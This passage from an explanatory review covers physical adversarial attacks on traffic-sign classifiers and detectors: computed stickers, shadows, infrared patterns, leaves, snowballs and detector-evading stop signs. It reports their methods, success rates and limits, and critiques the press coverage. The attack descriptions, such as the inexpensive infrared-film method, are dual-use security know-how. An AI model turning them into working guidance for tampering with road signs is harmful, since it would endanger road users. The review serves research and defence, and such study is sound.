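For the stationary tests, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). They used five angles up to 60 degrees at the shortest distance, fewer at middle distances, and only a head-on view from 25 feet onwards. A photograph of an altered sign counted as a success only if the network gave it the target label and correctly labelled a clean sign photographed from the same position. The network labelled every clean sign correctly, so the viewpoint alone can't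 explain its mistakes on the altered signs.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away. They made two recordings per sign, took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and passed the cropped image to the network.

| Altered sign | Network | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
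| Stop, poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Stop, art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Stop, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | |
| Right turn, poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | |
| Stop, art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each row describes one altered sign photographed repeatedly, and neighbouring video frames look much alike. Another set of stickers made by the same method could have scored noticeably higher or lower.

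In the drive-by tests, both networks labelled the sign "stop" again when the car was less than about 5 feet away. Evtimov and colleagues point out that this is too late for a car to react. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to classify only some of its frames and take a majority vote. A wrong label would have won that vote in both drive-by tests, because the correct frames were few and came at the end.

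The right-turn test shows that a model can also make the reverse mistake and classify a warning sign as a stop sign. The mask covered only the arrow, and the team raised λ so that the arrow would look faded rather than replaced. LISA-CNN never classified the sign correctly. It classified it as "stop" 11 times, "added lane" three times and "yield" once.

The team also attacked Inception-v3, a large network that other researchers had built to classify everyday photographs. It labelled a microwave with one sticker on it "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker "cash machine" in 10 of 14, and got the other four wrong as well. The method therefore isn't limited to small networks or road signs.

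### How narrow the wins were

A success rate treats a near tie in the same way as a landslide. Eykholt and colleagues also published the two highest probabilities for every stationary photograph, which show how close many of the results were. These are some of the figures for the art stickers:

| Position | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 feet, 0° | Speed limit 45 (64%), lane ends (11%) | Speed limit 80 (88%), speed limit 70 (7%) |
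| 5 feet, 15° | Speed limit 45 (39%), stop (30%) | Speed limit 80 (94%), stop (3%) |
| 5 feet, 45° | Speed limit 45 (37%), stop (31%) | Keep right (82%), speed limit 80 (12%) |
| 10 feet, 30° | Speed limit 45 (47%), stop (30%) | Speed limit 80 (77%), speed limit 100 (11%) |
| 15 feet, 0° | Speed limit 45 (79%), stop (5%) | Speed limit 80 (98%), speed limit 100 (1%) |
| 15 feet, 15° | Speed limit 45 (79%), stop (6%) | Stop (90%), speed limit 80 (6%) |
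| 40 feet, 0° | Speed limit 45 (68%), stop (14%) | Speed limit 80 (99%), speed limit 100 (0.2%) |

LISA-CNN classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, but in four of them that label got less than half of the probability, with "stop" second each time. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the margin was six percentage points, so a cloud or a slightly different crop might have reversed the result. The target label averaged 62 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for "stop" on the clean sign. This pattern fits the objective, which favours a modest lead from every viewpoint.

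With the right-turn poster, "stop" had an average probability of about 32 percent in the 11 photographs where it ranked first, and in one of them it tied with "yield" at 13 percent. The probabilities were much higher with the stop-sign poster, where "speed limit 45" averaged 80.5 percent and never fell below 57 percent.

Having the car ignore any label with a confidence below, say, 80 percent would be only a partial defence. On LISA-CNN, that rule would have rejected all 15 wrong labels caused by the art stickers, and few of the correct labels for clean signs, but it would have accepted 10 of the 15 wrong labels caused by the poster. Rejecting a wrong label also doesn't identify the sign as a stop sign, so the car might still fail to stop.

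The rule would have been even less effective on GTSRB-CNN, where 10 of the 12 successes had confidence above 80 percent. This network was also confident when it was right. At 15 feet, moving the camera 15 degrees to the side changed its answer from "speed limit 80" at 98 percent to "stop" at 90 percent.

### Conditions that helped the attack

Several features of the experiment made the attacker's job easier than it would be on a street.

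The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the altered signs lined up with the pictures they had used to compute the stickers. In a vehicle, a detector draws the box, and it won't draw it in quite the same place each time. When the team used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the art stickers' targeted success rate, which measures how often the network gave the label the team had chosen, fell to 70 percent on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label 90 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. The paper gives no figure for clean signs with the same random crops, so bad cropping alone may have caused some of these errors.

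The car never went faster than 20 mph (32 km/h), on a straight track in a mostly empty parking lot, while a member of the team held up the sign. The researchers did not control the lighting, which varied from indoor to outdoor, and nothing blocked the view. Evtimov and colleagues give a minimum stopping distance of about 45 feet at 30 mph, but they took all their stationary photographs from closer than that. The video is the only evidence for greater distances, and it may not cover the whole approach. A car at 20 mph takes 8.5 seconds to travel 250 feet, so two recordings at the usual 30 frames per second should yield about 51 sampled frames, and more at lower speeds. The tests included between 32 and 37. Either the phone recorded at a lower rate or the researchers left out some frames, perhaps those in which the sign was smallest. A stop sign 250 feet away would be only 10 pixels wide for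 a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

The attack was also white-box, meaning that it required access to the model's internals. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a vehicle's model by studying its outputs, and that perturbations often transfer between models. Both had been shown for digital attacks, but the team did not test either with these signs and lists physical black-box attacks as an open question.

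The team also compared the altered signs only with clean ones, not with signs carrying arbitrary stickers. Some of the misclassification could have come from covering part of the sign, which any sticker does. This can't explain the whole result, because random rectangles would be unlikely to produce the same chosen label from 15 positions. But without that comparison, we don't know how often ordinary vandalism would fool the same networks. The team ran no study with human observers either, so it is a reasonable but untested assumption that people would dismiss the stickers as graffiti.

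### The result and the headlines

The experiment settled a question that was open in 2017 by showing that someone who knows a network's weights can compute a fixed set of stickers that makes it give a chosen wrong label to a real stop sign across a range of distances and angles. One working example is enough to prove this, even with a small sample and favourable conditions. The result also gives reason to doubt that changing viewpoints and imperfect printing will protect classifiers automatically, since an attacker can account for both when computing the stickers. The success rates apply only to the two research networks and the handful of altered signs tested.

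News accounts presented this as an attack on vehicles. Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers had worked out how to "hack self-driving cars" with stickers. SC Media wrote that the researchers had tricked self-driving cars in 100 percent of test cases, and The Drive ran the headline *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*. Even *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on the security specialist's blog Schneier on Security, described the confused algorithms as those of self-driving cars.

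The drive-by tests used a car with a human driver, not a self-driving car. A phone in the car filmed the signs, and the researchers classified the frames after the drive. They did not study the rest of a vehicle's control system, and noted that future cars might not need to read signs if they had a database of sign locations. A summary by one of the groups involved, Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), correctly says that the researchers fed photographs into their own classifier.

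The most careful of the press reports, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), explained that the team had trained the classifier themselves and warned that real cars probably use more robust ones. But it also mentioned spray paint, which the team had not used. It described white-box access as the ability to show a system some signs and see how it responds, but the attack required much more access than that. A reader could easily have concluded that anyone who owned a car with a sign classifier could carry out the attack.

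The sign went to London in 2019 for the Science Museum's exhibition *Driverless: Who is in Control?*, according to UW Security and Privacy Lab's *In London?* (2019). The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, describes the markings as designed to confuse the computer inside an autonomous vehicle, but the markings had fooled only two image classifiers running on cropped photographs. Detectors are harder to fool because they take in the whole scene, according to Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues' *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017). Evidence from consumer vehicles came only later, including a study that UC Irvine (2025) announced eight years after the first headlines.

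## Shadows, coloured light, leaves and snow on the sign

Trees shade road signs, wet leaves stick to them and snow covers them. Since 2022, several research groups have looked for shadows, leaves and snowballs that make a classifier mislabel a sign. These would suit an attacker better than stickers, because a person can shade a sign without touching it, and anyone who notices a leaf will probably assume it fell there. The results would matter even if nobody attacked signs, because natural shadows, leaves and snow might cause the same mistakes.

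In nearly all of these experiments, a program tried many versions of the change and kept one that worked. This can prove that some leaf or shadow makes a classifier misread the sign, but it doesn't show how often a leaf that lands at random would do so.

### Shadows

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulated a shadow by darkening a triangle on each image of a sign. They based it on 400 photographs of real shadows, recording each colour as a lightness (L) and two tint values, A (green to red) and B (blue to yellow). In shaded areas, L averaged 43 percent of its value in lit areas, A 99 percent and B 90 percent. They therefore multiplied L inside the triangle by a factor k, usually 0.43, and left A and B unchanged.

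The red from the colour tests, (180, 30, 40), has a lightness of about 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the white letters have a lightness of 100. In the shadow, the red falls to 17 and the white to 43. The shaded letters are about as light as the sunlit red paint, and the border of the shadow adds a sharp new edge across the sign.

The program places the triangle by moving a group of candidate triangles around the sign. Each candidate moves towards the best position it has reached so far and the best that any candidate has reached. The attack is black-box, so the program can use only the network's probabilities. It stops when the label is wrong. On copies of the two networks from the sticker experiment, the attack succeeded on 98.23 percent of test images for LISA-CNN, after about 91 queries on average, and 90.47 percent for GTSRB-CNN, after about 127. With a faint shadow (k = 0.7), it still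 succeeded on 73 percent for LISA-CNN and 67 percent for GTSRB-CNN.

Zhong and colleagues first removed all images in which the sign was already dark. This probably excluded more stop signs than white speed-limit signs, because red paint is dark.

Their physical tests used only speed-limit signs. Outdoors, they shaded a 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed 220 frames while moving a camera towards it. They cropped each frame by hand, and the network mislabelled every one, usually as "speed limit 35". In a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, it mislabelled 95 to 100 percent of frames for four speed-limit signs. The network only has to misread one digit to turn 25 into 35, so these tests are weak evidence about real stop signs. They also couldn't reliably make the network produce a specific wrong label, probably because a triangle of shade offers too few ways to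 change the image.

People may also notice such a shadow. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a study of infrared lasers, points out that a shadow can look out of place. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) introduced reflective patches that work when headlights shine on them. Its participants rated signs on a five-point scale, with higher scores for signs that looked less natural. Ordinary signs averaged 1.81 and the new patches 2.04, but earlier kinds of attack scored at least 3.69.

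### Visible and invisible light

An attacker can also add light. In *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulated sunlight, headlights and flashlights falling on a sign. Their black-box program changes the light slightly and measures how the network's output changes to estimate which adjustment will most disrupt the classification. They report that the attack remained effective on every real sign they tested. Zhong and colleagues had tried the same type of method on shadows but gave it up, partly because the corners of a triangular shadow jump from one pixel to the next, which made the estimates unreliable.

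Other attacks use light that people can't see. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes patches of fluorescent material that an ultraviolet lamp activates. At night, the patches caused wrong labels in more than 80 percent of trials, but the lamp has to be fairly close to the sign because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), used an infrared flashlight and a transparent film, which together cost less than 50 dollars. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter, which they say is common in modern cars because filters are expensive and weaken night vision. They print a pattern of small squares on the film and shine the flashlight through it onto the sign. The squares block the infrared, so those parts of the sign look normal to the camera, while the rest changes colour.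 For each colour channel c, they model the change as

IR(c) = VIS(c) + ρ(c) · VIS(red)

Here VIS is the channel's value in ordinary light, and ρ is a factor that shrinks as daylight gets stronger and is largest for the red channel. A red or white surface therefore becomes brighter and redder, while black digits hardly change.

To find a pattern, the program moves some of the squares at random and keeps the new arrangement if it brings the network closer to the wrong label. In digital tests, the team tried to turn stop signs into chosen speed limits. The success rate depended strongly on the daylight falling on the sign:

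| Daylight (lux) | GTSRB network | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% | 98.5% |
| 2,000 | 69.2% | 97.3% |
| 4,000 | 15.1% | 59.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.3% | 25.8% |

This attack is mainly a threat at night, at dusk or in deep shade, because an open road in full daylight usually gets more than 10,000 lux. At about 1,000 lux, ten printed patterns all made the classifier read a real stop sign as the chosen speed limit, both indoors and in a parking lot. In cropped frames filmed from a moving car, the attack worked 96.3 percent of the time at 10 km/h and 84.5 percent at 30 km/h.

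When the researchers shone unpatterned infrared light on the sign, the network still labelled it correctly, so making the whole sign redder and brighter was not enough to change the label. This agrees with Berghoff and colleagues' finding that networks coped much better with even changes in brightness than with uneven ones. A triangular shadow also changes a sign's brightness unevenly.

### Leaves and snowballs

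A leaf changes the sign's brightness and colour too, but it also hides part of the sign. In Etim and Szefer's *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), a program pasted pictures of a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf onto five images of American signs. It tried leaves covering 10 to 50 percent of the sign's area, at eight rotations and a grid of positions, and kept the version that produced LISA-CNN's highest confidence in a wrong label.

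It found a harmful version for 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. The maple leaf changed the stop sign's label to "pedestrian crossing", at 59 percent confidence, but the oak and poplar leaves never changed it. No leaf changed the label of the yield sign. Etim and Szefer don't break down the results by size or rotation, so a reader can't tell whether the successful leaves were small or covered half the sign. The effect of colour is also unclear, because the three leaves differed in shape as well.

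*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, by the same two researchers, repeats the experiment with nine AI-generated pictures of snowballs and five images from Google Street View. The program succeeded in 43 of the 45 combinations. LISA-CNN labelled the clean stop sign correctly with 85 percent confidence, but all nine snowballs could change the label. The new label was "speed limit 25" for five snowballs, "yield" for two, and "speed limit 45" and "signal ahead" for one each. Six of the snowballs also changed the label of a right-turn sign to "stop".

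Both studies were entirely digital. A pasted picture doesn't reproduce the way real snow can slide, melt or stick in a layer thin enough to show some of the paint.

Results for the merge sign suggest that the details of the covering object matter little. With each of the three leaves and nine snowballs, the network labelled the sign "pedestrian crossing" with 96 to 97 percent confidence. Merge and pedestrian crossing signs are both yellow diamonds with a black symbol, so the network may output this label whenever something hides a particular part of the merge symbol.

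### Do disturbed edges explain the errors?

Filters in a network's early layers often respond to edges, so leaves may cause errors by adding edges or breaking up existing ones. Etim and Szefer ran a standard edge detector on the images before and after adding each leaf. They measured the total length of the edges, their direction, the average brightness of the pixels along them, and the position of their centre.

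If longer or broken edges caused the errors, the leaves that fooled the network should have changed the edge length more than the others did. They barely did. Edge length grew by 36.6 percent on average in the successful attacks and 34.2 percent in the failures. The centre of the edges actually moved further in the failures. Some individual results fit the explanation even less well:

| Sign and leaf | LISA-CNN's label | Increase in edge length | Change in edge brightness |
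|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, maple | Pedestrian crossing (59%) | 44.9% | 6.6% |
| Stop, oak | Stop (65%) | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop, poplar | Stop (88%) | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Yield, maple | Yield (70%) | 52.4% | 7.2% |
| Yield, oak | Yield (76%) | 27.2% | 5.9% |
| Yield, poplar | Yield (87%) | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing, oak | Signal ahead (80%) | 13.6% | 2.9% |

The maple leaf increased the yield sign's edge length by half without changing the label. The oak leaf made the network mislabel the pedestrian sign, even though this was the smallest increase in edge length among all 15 combinations. On both the stop and yield signs, the poplar leaf increased edge length more than the oak leaf did, but the network gave the correct label higher confidence with the poplar leaf.

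Edge brightness explains the errors better. It changed by an average of 7.5 percent in successful attacks and 3.7 percent in failed ones. On the stop and yield signs, the network's confidence in the true label also fell as the change in brightness grew. But the oak leaf fooled the network on the right-turn sign with a change of only 0.1 percent, so edge brightness can't explain every error either.

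The comparison has other weaknesses. Only the stop sign had both successes and failures, so most of the difference between the two outcomes is a difference between signs. The measurements also seem to come from larger images than the network processed. The clean stop sign has 4,468 edge pixels, but LISA-CNN's usual 32 × 32 input has only 1,024 pixels in total. Shrinking the image would remove many of the edges the detector found, such as the fine veins of a leaf.

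In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) covered the border of each sign with a thin computed ring and left the word or symbol in the middle untouched. The ring's width was 4 percent of the image's shorter side, and the ring covered less than a tenth of the pixels on average. Training penalised colours and textures that stood out from the sign. At its best, this white-box attack fooled four networks trained on Chinese signs in 80 to 92 percent of digital tests.

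Ji and colleagues then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The network they had attacked mislabelled 78.3 percent of these photographs, and three other networks mislabelled 43 to 52 percent. All four had correctly labelled the unaltered prints. A network can therefore mislabel a sign even when the whole symbol is visible. But they did not test a plain ring of the same width, so the errors could come from hiding the border, from the computed pattern, or from both.

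### Searched and random changes

If only 1 percent of the possible positions for a leaf cause an error, a program that tries 200 independent positions has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does. A search can therefore have a high success rate even if leaves are nearly always harmless. The hue tests on CIFAR-10 had already shown that a search causes many more errors than a single random shift.

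Zimmer and colleagues compared random infrared patterns with patterns found by a search. In digital tests on all 43 German sign classes, patterns with randomly placed squares fooled the classifier 45.4 percent of the time. Patterns found by the search, which took an average of 123 queries, fooled it 90.6 percent of the time. In tests of hiding signs from a detector, random patterns succeeded 67.4 percent of the time and searched patterns 98.3 percent. The random patterns consisted of between 64 and 768 tiny squares scattered over the image. Few natural changes look like that, so these results don't show how often a randomly placed leaf or shadow would fool a model.

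Zhong and colleagues report no success rate for randomly placed shadows, but they provide some indirect evidence by simulating a fixed piece of cardboard whose shadow moves with the sun. They positioned the cardboard so that its shadow would cause an error at 8:30 in the morning, then checked the network's output every second from 8:25 to 8:35. The network misclassified a German 30 km/h sign from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52 and classified it correctly for the rest of the ten minutes. Across eight speed-limit signs, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The same shadow was harmless shortly before and afterwards, which suggests that position matters a great deal. A tree's shadow might also pass through a harmful position, but this simulation can't show how often.

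Zhong and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with randomly placed shadows. After this, the search succeeded less often, but it still found a harmful shadow for 59 percent of the LISA images and 74 percent of the GTSRB images.

The leaf, snowball and edge-patch papers report only the most harmful version of each alteration and give no random baseline. For leaves and snowballs, the researchers could probably have calculated one from their own searches. Their programs tried the possible positions one by one, which took more than an hour and a half for each snowball on the stop sign. The share of positions that produced a wrong label would have shown how often a randomly placed snowball causes that network to mislabel the sign.

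### Repeated use of one small network

The shadow, leaf, snowball and infrared studies all used LISA-CNN, the small network from the sticker experiment. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but the four studies are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the attacks may all exploit the same unusual weakness in LISA-CNN. This matters most for leaves and snowballs, which the researchers tested on no other network and on only five images each.

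The copies of LISA-CNN in the shadow and infrared studies labelled 99.63 percent of their test images correctly, far more than the original did, so poor accuracy on clean signs doesn't explain the errors.

The infrared study also suggests that the problem isn't limited to small, old networks. Besides its GTSRB classifier, the team attacked ResNet-50 and two more recent designs, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, each with more than five times as many weights as the classifier. Searching directly on each of the four networks succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. Patterns computed for the small classifier transferred to ResNet-50 in 75 percent of cases and to the two newer designs in about 58 percent. These were digital tests in near-darkness, with squares covering up to three quarters of the image, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a single leaf. All four networks were research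 models for German signs, and the team did not test any carmaker's software.

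## Do the altered signs also fool detectors?

Most of the experiments so far used pictures already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene. In 2017, a group at the University of Illinois argued that this made altered stop signs much less dangerous than they seemed. The group was right about the signs that existed then, but within a year three teams, including the Illinois group, had made stop signs that detectors missed or mislabelled. The patterns on these signs had to be large and obvious.

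### Printed signs and a moving camera

As a car approaches a sign, the sign covers more of the camera's pixels. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore expected a perturbation to work only within a small range of distances. A car that took a running majority vote over its video frames would still recognise the sign.

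They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and tested them on YOLO, a detector trained on COCO. For 100 of the photographs, they altered the sign by three standard methods. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances, which stood for a few metres on a real road because the prints were so small. YOLO detected these shares of the printed signs:

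| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered with L-BFGS, an optimisation routine | 34% | 33% |
| Altered in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the clean ones, which fits the argument. But it missed 72 percent of the clean signs at that distance, so an attack could have lowered the detection rate by at most 28 percentage points. At 0.5 metres, two of the three methods roughly halved the detection rate.

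The researchers also altered 30 other photographs to fool a classifier, which produced coarser patterns. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47 percent of the one-step versions and 67 percent of the clean prints. From 1.5 metres, it detected 7 percent and 30 percent. Distance therefore doesn't always weaken a perturbation. The 7 percent is only two of the 30 signs, but the result suggests that a coarse pattern can remain effective when detail is lost better than a fine one can.

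In a small road test, the team attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, recording two frames per second. YOLO rarely missed an altered sign. On one drive, it labelled the sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest.

None of the three methods required a perturbation to work from more than one viewpoint. The experiment showed that perturbations computed for a single picture usually fail when the camera moves. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could compute a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

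### The sticker signs and two standard detectors

The sticker experiment, which appeared shortly afterwards, seemed to provide such a perturbation. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and drive-by videos from that experiment. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

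Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures printed in the sticker paper. In the videos, they detected the posters and the stickered signs about as well as real stop signs. Both did worse, especially YOLO, when the sign was small in the image. The paper gives no frame counts, on the grounds that the effects were "so strong that there is no point in significance testing". The evidence comes from a handful of signs and recordings, but anyone can check the public videos.

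Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why the cropped classifier had been easier to fool. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of viewing angle, so the classifier received nearly the same picture from every position. With such a small input, an attacker also had to change fewer pixels. In the version of YOLO they described, each prediction uses at least 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many.

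A detector also places its boxes inaccurately. Researchers score a box by its intersection over union:

IoU = area shared by the predicted and true boxes / area covered by either

They commonly accept a box with an IoU of 0.5. A box of the right size can reach that score even when shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the shared area is then two thirds of the box and the combined area is four thirds. After resizing to 32 pixels, this error would move every sticker by almost 11 pixels. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts would disrupt the pattern. When the sticker team tested partly random crops, the chosen wrong label became less common, but the networks still mislabelled most of the images, so shifts within the crop probably explain only part of the difference.

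The background may help a detector too. In the first Illinois study, cropping clean photographs to the sign lowered YOLO's detection rate from 30 to 11 percent.

The signs may also have failed to fool the detectors because the sticker team had computed its patterns for two sign classifiers, so running other models on them was a test of transfer. The patterns were also meant to produce a speed-limit label, which detectors trained on COCO can't give. The result therefore doesn't show how well a detector would withstand a pattern computed for it, and Lu and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't claiming detectors were immune.

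### What a perturbation must do to a detector

To fool a classifier, a perturbation only has to give one wrong label a higher score than "stop" on one crop. A detector makes many overlapping predictions, and the attacker has to make all of them wrong.

YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in total. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object, and the probability of each of 80 classes. The program multiplies the two numbers and discards every box whose best product is below a threshold t. In a hiding attack, the perturbation must therefore satisfy

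max P(s, b, stop) < t

where P is the stop-sign score and the maximum runs over every cell s and every box b.

Several boxes usually overlap the sign. To avoid reporting it several times, the program keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. To hide the sign, the perturbation has to push every box below the threshold, because if only the best box's score drops, the next best takes its place. If 20 boxes cover the sign and 19 fall below the threshold, the detector still reports a stop sign. As the car moves, the sign also grows in the image and shifts into other cells, so the same printed pattern has to suppress a different set of boxes in each frame.

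Faster R-CNN poses a similar difficulty because it may propose many regions of different sizes and proportions around one sign, and the perturbation has to make the model misclassify every one.

A detector is easier to attack than a classifier in one respect, because it can return no detection, while a classifier has to choose a label. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the sign doesn't need to make it look like something else.

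### Signs computed to fool detectors

The Illinois group was also the first of the three teams to publish an attack of this kind. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand so that a program could fit the same pattern to every frame. The program computed the pattern from 12 of the videos by lowering Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over the frames.

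A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single image. A pattern that worked across many frames had to alter the sign heavily, and a printed one had to alter it even more. The researchers stuck three printed patterns on a real sign and filmed them while driving past. Faster R-CNN detected the two milder versions in 65 and 43 percent of frames, compared with 58 and 48 percent for a clean sign nearby. It detected the most extreme version in 37 percent of frames and the clean sign in 74 percent. The clean sign was 20 inches wide and the altered ones were 30 inches, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the patterns.

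Detection depended heavily on the background. At close range, Faster R-CNN detected the most extreme sign in 48 of 51 frames against the sky but only 8 of 18 against trees. When the researchers confined the pattern to a small part of the sign, as with a sticker, it only occasionally fooled a detector, even in digital images. They concluded that predicting bounding boxes is a form of natural defence.

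The sticker team published its own detector attack in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, kept the structure of their earlier method but made the program minimise the highest stop-sign score in any cell or box of YOLO v2. Their first perturbations failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the program placed and rotated the sign at random in each round. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the perturbation with its total variation:

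TV = Σ |δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j)| + |δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j)|

This is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled patch adds to it throughout and a solid black rectangle only along its edges. Speckles blur away with distance, so the smoother patterns worked from further away.

The team tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers at its top and bottom. They filmed from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, then ran YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN on the recordings. The program had not used Faster R-CNN to compute the patterns. The figures give the share of frames in which each detector failed to report a stop sign:

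| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Outdoors, both signs would have fooled YOLO v2 under a majority vote, but neither would have fooled Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN results may even overstate the attack's success, because the program reported a sign only at a confidence of 80 percent or more, so a stop sign detected at 79 percent counted as missed. The tables also have no row for an unaltered sign, so the detectors' ordinary error rate in these recordings is unknown.

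The distances are a more serious limitation. The recordings began 30 feet from the sign, which is less than a car's stopping distance at 30 mph. At 30 frames per second, the outdoor recordings would have lasted about seven or eight seconds, so the camera approached the sign at roughly walking pace. Eykholt and colleagues listed moving vehicles among the questions for future work.

They also give preliminary results for an appearing attack. They put computed stickers on an office wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs there in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

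### ShapeShifter

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked the detector Faster R-CNN. They averaged the loss over all the regions the detector proposed around the sign, while randomly varying the sign's position, size and rotation. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the white word.

One pattern was meant to produce the label "person", a second the label "sports ball", and a third any wrong answer. In 15 indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the "person" pattern produced its label 13 times. The "sports ball" pattern produced its label only six times, but it prevented a "stop sign" label in 14 photographs. The third pattern produced a wrong answer in 11.

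For the drive-by tests, the team set up each altered sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove towards them from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN gave these results for the altered signs:

| Pattern | Frames | Stop sign | Another object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong answer | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

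The detector recognized the real sign in every frame, which rules out distance, lighting and camera quality as the main causes of the errors. The long approach is also much stronger evidence against the argument about changing distance than a recording that starts at 30 feet. Still, the drive-by results cover only three printed signs, with one video each.

Chen and colleagues call the patterns "overt" and say that a person would probably notice them, though not mistake the sign for anything else. One looks like a ball painted in the corner of the sign. When the team made the changes less visible, the "person" pattern succeeded in only 2 of the 15 indoor photographs instead of 13.

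Most of the patterns also worked poorly against other detectors. When the team ran seven others on the indoor photographs, all seven still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs of the third pattern. The "person" pattern worked better. Three detectors found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer, but the other four found one in at least 11. An attacker who didn't know which detector a car used could not have relied on any of these signs.

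### Patches on thousands of photographed signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark to measure how often patches would succeed on the many different signs along real roads. It contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, the researchers worked out how to tilt and scale a digital patch to match the sign's position. They also adjusted the patch's colours to the light:

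P' = αP + β

Here P is a colour value in the patch, α adjusts the contrast and β adjusts the brightness. The researchers estimated α and β from the sign. For example, a bright white patch becomes grey on a sign in shade. To check the method, they photographed 44 combinations of sign and scene with and without a real patch, and chose the adjustments that best reproduced the real patch's corners and colours.

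They computed one patch for each shape of sign with full access to the detector, then tested it on other signs of that shape. For comparison, they repeated the attack in the way many earlier digital studies had, by pasting a standard drawing of a sign onto background photographs. A success meant that the detector had found the clean sign but missed or mislabelled the patched one. These are the average success rates over 11 sign shapes and sizes, with the drawn signs first and the photographed signs second:

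| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1%, 39.2% | 88.6%, 38.9% | 56.9%, 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3%, 56.1% | 91.1%, 52.8% | 72.6%, 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6%, 82.0% | 100.0%, 86.1% | 96.4%, 83.5% |

The gap between drawn and photographed signs was larger for octagons. With Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch worked on 97.5 percent of drawn octagons but 27.7 percent of photographed ones. With YOLOF, a more recent relative of YOLO, the rates were 86.5 and 18.6 percent. With DINO, the newest of the three detectors, the patch worked on 2 percent of photographed octagons. The averages are higher partly because some sign classes differ only in size, so calling a small diamond a large one counts as a successful attack.

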